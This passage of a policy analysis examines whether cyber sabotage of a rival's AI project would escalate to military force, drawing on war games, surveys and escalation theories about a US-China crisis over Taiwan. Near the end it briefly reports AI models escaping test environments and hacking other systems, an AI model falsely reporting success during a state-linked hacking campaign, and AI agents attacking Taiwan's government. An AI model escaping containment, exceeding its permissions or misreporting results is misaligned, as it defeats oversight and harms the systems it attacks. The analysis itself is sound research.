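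The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system by hacking. The researchers told teams with a vulnerability that the neighbour could do the same to them. They described the hack as likely to work, but said that nobody knew how long the access would last.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
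|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the rate above | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Did not have it | Did not have it | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Did not have it | Did not have it | 0% |

Most of the vulnerable teams became more cautious, although many scholars had expected them to be the most dangerous because a government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the exploit did in the second.

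Nuclear use was rare, so the percentages in the last column come from very few teams. If the four groups were about the same size, each had fewer than 30 teams, and the 21% and 11% represent about six and three teams. The evidence on conventional attacks is broader. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. All but four of these plans included hacking the command system, and 19 combined the hack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

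Players were also overconfident. Just over 30% of the teams without the exploit still included it in their plans for the second scenario. Many players who used it called it a "less escalatory option" because it was covert and the neighbour might not trace it. Nobody played the neighbour, so the game did not test whether these players were right.

The vulnerability also created a different danger, because some teams tried to make sure they could still retaliate by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or by planning to automate the launch. One of these teams ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful hack of the command system. Any government that believes a rival can disable something vital may look for similar ways to guarantee a response, some of which would make accidents more likely.

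The players' eagerness to hack seems to contradict the Naval War College games. Timing may explain part of the difference, since use of the exploit roughly doubled or more after the invasion, and the American officials had also waited for conventional attacks. Schneider and colleagues also gave teams the exploit and told them it would probably work, which may have encouraged them to use it. Their players were a broader group too, though those who used the exploit included nuclear and cyber experts.

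Secret access made its owner bolder, and hidden access to a rival's AI project could have a similar effect, especially if the owner feared losing that access soon. Schneider later argued in *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* that the danger depends on how a network is built. Highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate escalation, while complicated and entangled ones make inadvertent escalation more likely.

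### Attacks with the same effects but different means

In a study published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans react differently to a cyber attack than to a physical attack that does the same harm. Nearly 1,100 Americans read about an attack on the country's critical infrastructure. The researchers varied how much harm it did and whether it was a cyber attack, an air strike or a nuclear attack.

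When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyber attack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. So the means of attack mattered even when the effects were the same, though 42% is still a lot of support for bombing another country over a cyber attack. The study divided its respondents among at least six versions of the story, with fewer than 200 readers each on average. The groups were so small that the true gap in support between cyber and conventional attacks could be anything from a few points to more than 20.

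Kreps and Schneider offered possible reasons for the gap. Identifying a hacker is harder than identifying a bomber, deaths from a power cut may come days later, and malware is less frightening than an explosion. Respondents may also have struggled to imagine a cyber attack that kills. That last reason may be weaker now, because hackers have since started fires in French shops.

Later research suggests that an attack's effects also influence support for retaliation. *Responding to Uncertainty* reviews studies that found support for retaliation after cyber attacks that caused casualties, but a preference for restraint after interference in elections. It also cites Snider and colleagues (2021), who found that people's sense of threat strongly affects their support for retaliation. *Responding to Uncertainty* itself argues that covertness matters, whether the attack is cyber or kinetic. If people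 hold back because covert attacks leave them unsure what happened or who did it, they may hold back less over AI sabotage when each side has already advertised its readiness to carry it out.

In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of a cyber attack at once and found that Americans supported retaliation in kind. According to The World's summary, *Ladder theory part II* (2022), deaths drew the harshest responses. But respondents thought billions of dollars in economic damage justified about the same retaliation as several deaths. The attacker's motive and the type of target mattered less.

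Sabotage of AI projects could cause billions of dollars in losses, which the public might take as seriously as a deadly attack. But if people care little about what the target was, they may not share their government's view that an AI project is vital. The government could then be angrier than its public, and surveys of the public would understate the risk of escalation.

Another poll asked about a real case, the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers spied on American government agencies through a software supplier. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that half of women supported sanctions, 27% supported a cyber attack in return and 13% supported a physical response. Only 48% of Americans said they had seen some or a lot of news about the hack, which suggests that even a serious intrusion may put little pressure on a government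 to retaliate if most of the public barely notices it.

### A crisis survey in three countries

Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 survey for the Atlantic Council is unusual because it included people outside the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised an invented country, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons and similar military strength, and they had a territorial dispute and a recent history of crises.

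Each respondent read one of four versions of the scenario, which differed in whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green had cyber options for its response. Respondents could recommend that Green de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. The last two columns of the table combine the counts that the Atlantic Council published for each version.

| Country | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate | Escalate after a cyber incident | Escalate with no cyber incident |
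|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

Respondents' nationality strongly affected whether they chose to escalate, but the cyber incident had almost no effect. Across the three countries, 10.5% chose to escalate after a cyber incident and 10.3% without one. With about 1,500 people in each group, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2.5 percentage points. Escalation here included expelling diplomats and imposing embargoes as well as military strikes, so support for military force was lower than these figures.

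None of these studies drew its sample from China. The Russian results come closest to evidence from an authoritarian great power. Russians were the most likely to recommend escalation, although about half wanted to de-escalate. Of the 77 Russians who chose to escalate and had cyber options, 24 picked an attack on Purple's nuclear command system, compared with 8 of 54 Americans. These groups are small and the differences in this part of the survey are hard to interpret, but they suggest that researchers should not assume Chinese respondents would answer like Americans.

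Jensen and Valeriano argued that cyber options gave respondents an alternative to force. Among respondents who chose a proportional response, 24% of those with cyber options recommended a show of military force, compared with 37% of those without them. Jensen and Valeriano linked the American part of this result to the United States' decision in June 2019 to hack Iran after calling off air strikes.

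But targeted sanctions fell by almost exactly the same amount, from 37% to 24%. Respondents with cyber options had more choices, which may have reduced the share choosing each of the other measures. The result is compatible with cyber options replacing force, but it is no evidence that they replaced force more than they replaced other measures.

### Why officials fear cyber attacks that they would tolerate

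The surveys and games seem to conflict about how dangerous cyber operations are. Members of the public are less willing to use force after a cyber attack than after a physical one, which suggests that cyber operations are fairly safe. But officials avoid launching such operations in a crisis because they expect them to provoke force.

In the Naval War College games, the officials who worried that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war also declined to respond to cyber attacks on their own side. They expected the adversary to react more strongly than they did, so the division is not simply between the public and officials.

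They may have misjudged the adversary. If so, cyber sabotage is safer than officials believe, and the threat of sabotage is less credible than it could be, because a government that fears escalation will hesitate to carry it out. Or they may have been right that another country would react differently. The United States can absorb a cyber attack because it has many other ways to respond, while a weaker state might feel it had to act at once.

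The same fear may explain both kinds of restraint. A player who thinks the crisis could become a nuclear war has a reason not to launch a cyber attack and a reason not to respond to one. In that case, restraint would weaken if leaders came to think hacking was safe.

Some experts seem to have moved in that direction. In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Marks (2019) quoted Schneider on an "emerging consensus" that cyber attacks aren't unusually escalatory. According to C4ISRNET, she said at a January 2020 event that the United States could take more risks in cyberspace than it had before. Players in her later nuclear war game showed where this confidence could lead when they hacked a nuclear command system, partly because they thought it was a mild option. Evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate could encourage governments to attempt the kind of operation that the evidence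 does not cover.

### Fischerkeller's objection

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, argues that none of this work shows that cyber operations calm a crisis. He distinguishes ongoing relations between rivals from militarized crises, as scholars of conventional conflict have long done. By one definition, 62% of militarized disputes qualify as crises, and by a stricter one, 23% do. Fischerkeller finds that no cyber dispute in Valeriano, Jensen and Maness's data qualifies under either definition, so a record of restraint between rivals can't be extended to a crisis over Taiwan.

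He objects that the survey researchers decided in advance which responses counted as de-escalatory. Respondents first said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. They then saw a list of actions that matched their choice, and half of the lists included cyber options. Respondents who wanted to de-escalate often picked the cyber options labelled as de-escalatory, but this doesn't show that those options would calm the crisis, because the researchers never tested how Purple would react.

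The options offered in the three-country survey strengthen this objection. The cyber options for de-escalating were publicly calling for limits on cyber attacks, warning about escalation, protecting networks and asking social media companies to remove propaganda. None of these is a cyber operation as defined here. Among people who chose a proportional response and had cyber options, 56% chose to strengthen Green's own defences and only 8% chose to deface a website. The survey therefore provides very little evidence on whether offensive hacking, let alone sabotage, can offer a way to de-escalate.

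Fischerkeller's order of events also weakens Jensen and Valeriano's finding that Russians were more likely to de-escalate when they had cyber options. If respondents chose their approach before they saw the options, the options can't have influenced that choice. The difference was also only about five points, which could be chance.

The best reply is that his objection applies to cyber operations as a way to calm a crisis, and much less to whether they provoke force. The hypothetical crisis was militarized and involved two nuclear powers. Respondents chose whether to escalate before seeing any labelled options, so the labels can't have affected the comparison between crises with and without a cyber incident. In that comparison, the respondents' side was the target, and the incident made almost no difference to whether they escalated. Players in the Naval War College games also faced cyber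 attacks against them during a crisis, and they didn't respond to those attacks.

Fischerkeller cites the Naval War College games to argue the opposite, because the players said that cyber operations were escalatory. But this is evidence of what the players believed about an adversary, and their own behaviour as victims suggests the opposite. He also cites Kreps and Schneider's survey, which varied the means of an attack on the United States. They report that respondents were less willing to retaliate against a cyber attack, which is a reason to expect less escalation.

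The evidence from these surveys and war games has limits. A brief mention of a cyber incident in a survey may worry people less than the loss of a national project would. The public doesn't decide whether to escalate, and the officials in the war games all played for the United States.

The nuclear command game, which appeared after Fischerkeller's essay, supports his worry in a different way. In the game, cyber weapons made a crisis more dangerous, mainly by making the teams that had them more aggressive. The danger therefore came mainly from the attacker, whereas most public debate is about whether the victim of a cyber attack will respond with force. Iran is a similar case, since the states that had sabotaged its nuclear programme later bombed it.

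### The missing experiment on AI sabotage

None of these games or surveys isolates the effect of sabotaging an AI project, in a Taiwan crisis or outside one. For *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri put American policymakers through games about a deadly cyber attack on the United States and concluded that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. If so, the American response to the sabotage of an AI project could depend heavily on which officials made the decision.

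The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental games on AI and nuclear risk. The recent tabletop exercise it cites, on AI in nuclear command systems, was not an experiment. In *Playing the Future*, Curry replays real cyber operations as games to work out what the attackers intended and how effective they were. Replays can make a scenario more realistic, but the operations they draw on don't include the sabotage of a major AI project.

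A direct test would have teams play a government whose national AI project has lost a year of progress. Some teams would learn that hackers had caused the delay, others that a bomb had, and others that it was an engineering failure. The researchers would also vary whether a crisis over Taiwan was under way. Comparing the teams' responses would show how much the means of sabotage affected them, and whether a crisis changed that effect.

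Such a test would need many players. Suppose that 10% of teams would use force after an engineering failure and 20% would after a cyber attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

teams in each group. With five players to a team, that is nearly 1,000 people per group. Schneider and colleagues had fewer than 30 teams per group, which is enough to detect large effects but not a doubling of a small risk. A survey could reach the necessary numbers much more easily, and a few games with experienced officials could then examine how groups reach their decisions.

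## Why states hold back: the intelligence contest and other explanations

Nobody has tested how a government would respond to the sabotage of its AI project, so any prediction has to rely on an explanation of why states have held back. Some scholars see cyber conflict as a contest between intelligence services. Others argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation, or that rivals have tacitly agreed to compete below the level of armed conflict.

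All of these explanations fit the record of incidents between rival states, so we can't tell from the record which is right. Their predictions differ for cases where a target matters more or the tools improve.

### Cyber conflict as a contest between spies

Rovner (2019) argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* that most activity in cyberspace has little to do with military force. He is a political scientist who had just spent a year as a scholar in residence at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. In his account, rival intelligence services collect information about each other; exploit it, for example by copying a weapon from stolen designs; covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances; sabotage each other's capabilities; and place assets in advance so that they can gather intelligence if war comes.

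A military contest tests physical strength, and states often conduct it in the open because they want rivals to see how strong they are. Spies want to keep rivals uninformed. A war also has to end, while spying can go on indefinitely, so an intelligence service that loses a secret this year can try to steal one back next year.

This is partly why governments put up with losses. Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, pointed out that nobody is likely to believe a threat to answer espionage with violence, which probably explains why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Spying is also cheap enough to try again after a failure. In a debate about Rovner's idea published the same year, *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* (Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, 2020), US Cyber Command historian Michael Warner added that each side values the secrets it steals,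 and that shutting out every enemy spy would take extreme vigilance. Both sides therefore accept some theft so that they can continue their own.

Rival intelligence services also develop unwritten rules. During the Cold War, American and Soviet services expected each other to use aggressive counterintelligence, but not to target family members. A service that broke such a rule risked diplomatic damage that outweighed the value of anything it might learn. Rules like these take years to form, so they may not yet cover AI projects, which are a new target.

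Sabotage is a small part of the intelligence contest. Every organisation suffers delays and breakdowns, which Rovner calls friction, and a saboteur adds to them until staff become frustrated and blame each other. His examples were the centrifuges at Natanz, the computers at Saudi Aramco and reported American interest in disabling North Korean missiles before launch. All the targets belonged to regional powers. He thought that great powers had only prepared to sabotage each other, perhaps because going further was too risky. If he is right, there are almost no cases of sabotage between great powers for the theory to explain, and nobody knows whether a great power would tolerate being sabotaged by another.

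Rovner's wording leaves some doubt about which kinds of sabotage he means. In 2019 he wrote of disabling a rival's capabilities in general, but in the 2020 debate he wrote of disabling its "intelligence capabilities". An AI project easily fits the earlier wording, but fits the later one only if spies use it. The change may be accidental, since he still gave Natanz as an example. But he clearly excludes major attacks on critical infrastructure, because they would harm civilians and could provoke a "ferocious response".

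He also acknowledged that he knew of no theory that explains when and why great powers tolerate each other's intelligence work. The idea of an intelligence contest therefore describes well what governments have tolerated, but is a poor guide to how much more they would tolerate.

### Objections to the intelligence contest

Warner's main objection is that some online operations are now so large that they differ in kind from spying. Secrecy used to keep intelligence operations small, because every extra participant made exposure more likely. The internet loosened that limit. By the end of the 2016 American election, a Russian propaganda company could reach millions of people through social media.

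Jon Lindsay replied that hacking, even at scale, still works by deception, which leads the target to act against its own interests without knowing it. He added that Cyber Command has institutional reasons to describe hacking in military terms. He compared its doctrine to the US Air Force's early belief that bombing alone could win wars, which helped the Air Force justify its independence. This is a fair warning about Warner, who works for Cyber Command, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

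The evidence favours Lindsay's view on the narrower question of military responses. Scale alone has not been enough to provoke military force. Even NotPetya, which spread around the world, drew only public blame and sanctions.

Warner's other objection is more relevant to AI projects. He sees strategic cyber conflict as an ideological struggle between liberal states and regimes that believe the Western internet threatens their hold on power. Hackers can now reach assets a regime cannot do without. A leader who believes survival is at stake may not see an intrusion as routine spying. Beckerman allowed for the same exception in her study of Iran and Saudi Arabia.

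In the same debate, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, argued that small gains can add up to strategic ones. A United Nations panel estimated in 2019 that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by hacking banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. No single theft was worth a war, but together they weakened the sanctions meant to restrain the country's nuclear programme. Thefts of AI research could add up in the same way, and a government might tolerate each one and only later realise how much its rival had gained.

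Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College objected that states are not the main players. Three American students wrote malware to disrupt rival hosts of the game Minecraft, and other attackers reused the code after it became public. Her point matters for AI because private companies own many of the leading projects. These companies are not party to any understanding between spy services, and they may publicise an attack that a government would rather keep quiet. Security researchers publicised Stuxnet, a US and Israeli operation, after they found it.

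In *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, Poznansky (2021) raised the objection that bears most directly on sabotage. He argued that Rovner had combined two activities with different aims and different reasons for secrecy. In espionage, a state steals information to use later and keeps the theft secret to protect its access. In covert action, which includes sabotage, the state wants the effect itself and hides its role for political reasons, such as avoiding escalation or a nationalist backlash.

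Victims also have more ways to respond to covert action than to spying, because a government can hardly punish a rival for spying that its own agencies will keep doing. If Poznansky is right, tolerance of spying is weak evidence that states would tolerate sabotage. The incident data partly support him, since spying drew little retaliation while disruption and degradation drew more.

A victim may still tolerate sabotage, but for a different reason. Poznansky notes that rivals can often see who is behind a covert operation even when the public can't. If the attacker hid its role to avoid escalation, the two governments may be able to bargain tacitly over what they will accept. But this works only while both keep quiet, and a company, a journalist or a boastful official could make the attacker's role public.

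Spying and sabotage are also hard to separate in practice, because access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage, as Poznansky notes of the SolarWinds intrusion.

### Imperfect tools

Borghard and Lonergan attribute restraint to the weapons themselves. A state that wants to hit back hard in a crisis needs access to an important target, which it may not have. Planners at Cyber Command estimated in 2009 and 2010 that finding and pinning down a target made up the first 90% of the work, whether the aim was reconnaissance, defence or attack. Gathering the intelligence for an operation may take 100 times the effort of carrying it out.

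The most valuable targets are usually the hardest to reach. Operators often keep critical control systems off the internet and run them on customised equipment that few outsiders understand. Having a person on site is the most reliable way in, but also the riskiest and most expensive.

Access does not last either. In 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said that cyber tools "rarely last 6 months", in contrast to guided bombs, which can stay useful for five to 15 years. A defender can close the security hole with a software update, sometimes without knowing that anyone was using it.

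Using a cyber tool also tends to make it useless, because the attack shows the defender how the intruder got in. The attacker often loses a source of intelligence too, since spying and sabotage rely on the same access. A government may decide that reading a rival's files is worth more than wiping them.

Even a successful cyberattack usually does limited harm. Borghard and Lonergan used Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, to estimate the worst that hackers could do to a power grid. The storm directly or indirectly caused 159 deaths in the country, about 50 of them from the long power cuts. Even a limited conventional attack could kill far more. But deaths are a poor measure of harm to an AI project, both here and in the incident dataset's severity scale.

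A victim that wants to respond in kind may first have to identify its attacker and gain new access to the attacker's networks. Borghard and Lonergan expect the resulting delays to calm a crisis.

They answer several objections to their own theory:

- A rich state can break in well before a crisis, as Russia apparently did with American infrastructure. They reply that defenders may find the intruders first, and that access is hard to maintain once both sides start attacking. The reply works better for a long exchange than for a single opening strike, which is what the sabotage of an AI project would probably be.
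- A state might use its access quickly for fear of losing it. They accept that this could happen when the stakes are high, but stress that using the access almost guarantees its loss.
- Two governments may judge the same damage differently. Borghard and Lonergan recommend better communication, such as the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their nuclear hotline centres for cyber incidents.

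The theory creates a dilemma for deterrence based on sabotage. If cyber operations provoke little because they achieve little, they may also be too weak to stop a rival's AI project. If an operation did stop the project, there would be much less reason to expect a mild response.

Weak cyber tools can also make force more likely. Borghard and Lonergan worry that a state may turn to force because it lacks a cyber option. A government that had lost its most valuable project to hackers, and had no access to its rival's, would be close to that position. They acknowledge that leaders' decisions depend on the interests at stake and their attitude to risk as well as on technical features.

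### Agreed competition

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, attribute states' restraint to what they can gain without fighting. They borrow the idea of an "agreed battle" from Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who wrote *On Escalation*. In an agreed battle, both sides have reasons not to escalate and learn through experience which moves are within the rules. Neither side has to sign anything or even fully understand the arrangement. According to a Lawfare commentary on their idea, an agreed battle may hold only for a time.

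Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have tacitly settled on a lower and an upper bound for their behaviour in cyberspace. The lower bound is inactivity. Computer networks constantly connect every state to its rivals, so a state that does nothing loses ground to those that keep probing. The upper bound is an operation with effects equivalent to those of an armed attack. Between the two, a state can gain power through many small operations with little risk of war.

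Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition*, gave another reason to stay under the upper bound. A state that crossed it would give its victim grounds to respond with conventional weapons and call it self-defence. They assume the victim of such a serious attack would probably find out who was responsible. Fischerkeller's institute did this work under a contract for Cyber Command, so Lindsay's warning about institutional interests applies here too.

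"Agreed" does not mean that states approve of what their rivals do. The United States has never accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued in 2019 that states understood the outer bounds but were still working out what was acceptable within them.

The idea is hard to test, because whenever a serious operation draws no military response, one can conclude afterwards that it fell within the bounds. The threshold of an armed attack is supposed to prevent this, but it is unclear where that threshold lies. Stuxnet physically broke machinery, as a small bomb might have, yet Iran did not respond as if to an armed attack.

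Fischerkeller and Harknett list three ways the arrangement could break down. Some states might try to make very disruptive operations seem normal. Uncertainty about what is acceptable could lead to escalation that nobody wanted. And if one side kept losing, its relative power would decline, giving it more reason to escalate deliberately to armed conflict.

The danger from a declining power is an instance of the commitment problem. A race for a decisive lead in AI could produce exactly this kind of lasting imbalance, so agreed competition suggests restraint in ordinary times but casts doubt on it during such a race. Both camps in the 2020 debate also drew their evidence from states that were not already in a militarized crisis or at war.

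The table shows what each explanation implies if conditions change. These are inferences from the theories, and not all of them appear in the original works.

| Explanation | Why states hold back | If tools improve | If the target matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence contest | They expect rivals to spy, and both sides follow unwritten rules | Little change, as long as operations still look like spying | Depends on whether the rivals consider the target off-limits |
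| Imperfect tools | Operations are slow to prepare, fragile and limited in effect | Restraint weakens | Force becomes more likely, especially if the victim has no cyber reply |
| Agreed competition | They can gain at less risk by staying below the level of armed attack | More operations below that level | Restraint holds unless one side expects to fall behind for good |

### Escalation by indirect routes

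These explanations mostly concern direct exchanges, in which one state hacks another and the victim decides how to respond. Whyte (2020), in *Beyond tit-for-tat in cyberspace*, argues that this focus is too narrow because escalation can also come indirectly, through the effect of hostile operations on a country's doctrine and domestic politics.

American policy after 2016 is a plausible example. The Obama administration's immediate response to Russia's election interference was mild, but within two years the United States had loosened its rules on cyber operations and Cyber Command had adopted a strategy of constantly confronting rivals in their own networks. A count of responses within one year of an incident would not include this kind of change, because a new doctrine takes longer to write and is not aimed at any single operation.

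*Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) describes other indirect routes to escalation. Dozens of countries have set up cyber commands, which have an incentive to attack rivals to justify their existence, and the rivals may then expand their own commands. Secrecy can also mislead the public. An attack that seems unprovoked may be a proportionate response to an operation that only a few officials know about, and voters could demand harsh retaliation.

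How leaders think about cyber conflict may also matter. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) argues that treating states' dealings in cyberspace as either war or peace misrepresents them and risks unnecessary escalation. A leader who thinks of hackers as soldiers is more likely to consider a military reply than one who thinks of them as spies.

So far, these indirect routes seem to have led to more hacking but not to force.

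### The conditions of restraint

Together, the theories imply six conditions that have helped to keep cyber conflict below the level of force.

| Condition | Why it encourages restraint | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and temporary effects | The victim can repair the damage | A lasting loss, such as a year of progress |
| Deniability | The victim can avoid a public response | Only one plausible culprit, or an attacker who takes credit |
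| Modest stakes | A war would cost more than the victim has lost | A target that the victim thinks will decide its future power |
| Value in keeping access | An attack would reveal the tool and end the spying | Access that is about to expire anyway |
| Time to reflect | Tempers cool and officials find alternatives | A deadline that forces a quick decision |
| Expected future rounds | A state that breaks the rules can expect the same in return | A belief that the contest will soon be over |

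Deniability depends on how many plausible suspects there are. In the 2020 debate, Lindsay argued that identifying an attacker is hard only when there are many suspects and the victim is unwilling to invest in finding the culprit. It is much easier when only one or two states have the necessary skill and the circumstances point to one of them. If someone sabotaged the leading American AI project, Washington would suspect Beijing immediately. The two governments could still pretend not to know, but that would be a political choice.

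Scholars disagree about whether a delay between a cyber operation and the reply helps calm a crisis. Borghard and Lonergan think it does. Healey and Singh, drawing on control theory, the study of how systems respond to feedback, think long delays make conflict harder to manage. A government can't easily tell whether its last move calmed or provoked its rival if the reaction comes a year later, and it may mistake a delayed reply for an unprovoked attack. Iran's attack on Saudi Aramco, for example, may or may not have been a late reply to Stuxnet.

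Both arguments can be right. Delay probably lowers the chance that an angry government orders a strike within days, but it also makes it harder for rivals to learn each other's limits.

Expected future rounds matter because unwritten rules have no court to enforce them. Suppose that a state would gain g by breaking a rule today, and that its rival would then ignore the rule too, at a cost to the state of L in every later round. As in the bargaining model, the state gives each round a weight of d relative to the one before. It also thinks that the contest will continue from each round to the next with probability s, and that nothing the rival does will matter once it ends. Breaking the rule pays when

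g > L × ds / (1 − ds).

If L = 1 and d = 0.9, a state that is sure the contest will continue (s = 1) benefits from breaking the rule only if the gain exceeds 9. If it thinks the contest has an even chance of ending after each round (s = 0.5), a gain of about 0.8 is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a race that states expect to end is more dangerous than ordinary rivalry. Cold War spies observed rules partly because they expected to face each other again the next year.

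### AI and the difficulty of cyber operations

Borghard and Lonergan published their argument in 2019, when cyber operations needed a lot of skilled labour. But it has long been fairly easy to cause broad disruption and hard to damage a particular, well-protected system. Healey and Singh point out that poorly resourced teenagers have carried out some very damaging campaigns, including one that disrupted major casinos.

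AI is now reducing the labour needed to break into computer systems. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The hackers succeeded against only a few targets, and the model's reports of success were sometimes false. The campaign was espionage, so it is evidence about the labour needed to break in, not the labour needed for sabotage.

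In July 2026, AI agents launched 12 waves of attacks on Taiwan's government in four days. A *Taipei Times* editorial, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, described this as probably the first disclosed fully autonomous AI attack on a government. But it also called the attack a mixture of manual work, conventional hacking and AI agents, so people probably still did part of it. Dream Security, the Israeli company that detected the intrusion, reported that the attackers had built their system from open-source AI agents. It also found internal messages in simplified Chinese, which suggest a link to China but don't prove one.

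If open-source agents are good enough for this kind of work, many more groups could run campaigns that used to need a large team. But the editorial did not report any lasting damage, and neither case shows that AI can replace the detailed knowledge of a target that an operation like Stuxnet required.

Easier preparation could weaken the "imperfect tools" explanation, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state keeps access to a target for *a* months before the defender closes it, then needs *b* months to get back in. The state has a usable option for *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time.

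| Access lasts | Regaining it takes | Share of the time that the option exists |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 33% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 86% |
| 1 month | 12 months | 8% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 50% |

The six-month figure comes from Nakasone's remark, and the other figures are illustrative. If AI helps only attackers, the option exists most of the time. If it helps only defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses sooner, the option almost disappears. If it speeds up both sides to the same one-month pace, attackers still have an option more often than before. Healey and Singh also think AI could shift the balance either way and doubt that anyone can yet predict the result with much confidence.

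If cyber operations became easier to mount, several of the conditions of restraint would weaken. An attacker would have less reason to save a tool it could replace in weeks, and the pauses between attacks would shrink, which should lead to more intensification. The effect on escalation to force is less clear, because a victim that could respond with a cyber operation would be less likely to see missiles as its only option. The limited effects of most operations, the modest stakes and the expectation of future rounds depend much less on how easy hacking is.

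Taiwan has not used force in response to Chinese cyber intrusions, even though its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.6 million a day in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. But Taiwan is much weaker than China, so its restraint, like Iran's after Stuxnet, may reflect the balance of power more than any feature of cyber operations.

AI could also make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. The editorial noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported models that escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. A government accused of sabotage could now blame an agent that had acted on its own, and the victim might struggle to prove otherwise. A government could also mistake a runaway agent for a rival's attack and respond to something nobody had ordered.

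## What a military crisis over Taiwan would change

Several conditions that encourage restraint would disappear early in a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders would have little time to reflect, the stakes would be very high, and either side might think the contest was about to be settled permanently. Nearly all the evidence on how states respond to hacking comes from periods without these pressures.

### Stakes, time and the chance of war

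Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, takes his definition of a militarized crisis from Richard Ned Lebow, who studied how crises turn into wars. By this definition, leaders in a crisis believe that a rival threatens something of strategic importance, that they must act soon, and that any response short of giving in makes war much more likely.

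A Taiwan crisis would have all three features. Beijing treats control of the island as a core national interest, and Washington would worry about losing its allies' trust if it abandoned Taiwan. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so a Chinese blockade would force decisions within weeks. Each government would also know that the other was considering an attack.

These features change how a cyber operation looks to its victim. A government might treat a computer failure at a port as a crime in a quiet year, but in a crisis the same failure could stop troops from leaving. Officials who would normally take weeks to trace an intruder might have only an afternoon, and they would already be looking for signs that war was about to start. Fischerkeller points out that events that look like accidents at other times are more likely to look suspicious in a crisis.

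He thinks a crisis raises the risk of both inadvertent and accidental escalation. States have few shared rules about hacking each other in a crisis. In 2021, United Nations working groups agreed that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace but did not agree on how. Planners also can't be sure what their own attacks will do. They may not understand the target system, the code may spread to other networks, and damage to a local power grid may cascade into a larger one. Some networks serve both soldiers and civilians, so an attack aimed at an army could also cut off civilians.

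This argument is deductive, as Fischerkeller says. It is a good reason not to rely on the peacetime record, but it doesn't show that hacking in a crisis would lead to the use of force. He also claims that unintended escalation is arguably more likely than a calming effect, based partly on the Naval War College games, in which American officials feared cyber attacks but didn't respond to them.

### Reversible attacks as an off-ramp

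An attacker can sometimes undo a cyber attack, for instance by handing over the key to files it encrypted. According to American military doctrine, effects that its forces can recall or end may carry a lower risk of retaliation. The cyber conflict scholars Max Smeets and Herbert Lin suggested that reversibility could also help a state coerce a rival, because the rival knows the damage can be undone if it gives in.

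Fischerkeller thinks reversible attacks fail in a crisis because the opponent may conclude that the attacker isn't committed and push harder. He relies on Thomas Schelling, the Cold War theorist of bargaining, who argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. If two drivers are heading towards each other and one visibly can't turn, the other has to. A state that can undo its attack is like a driver who can still turn. Fischerkeller expects China in particular to push harder, citing Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who wrote in 2020 that Chinese leaders strongly believe the United States is in decline.

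The nearest test, the American hacking of Iran in June 2019, had an ambiguous result. Iran didn't respond with force and the immediate crisis eased, but three months later drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in an attack that Washington blamed on Iran. Schelling's logic also applies best to a state trying to win the confrontation. If both sides want a way out, it can help to keep one open, as John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

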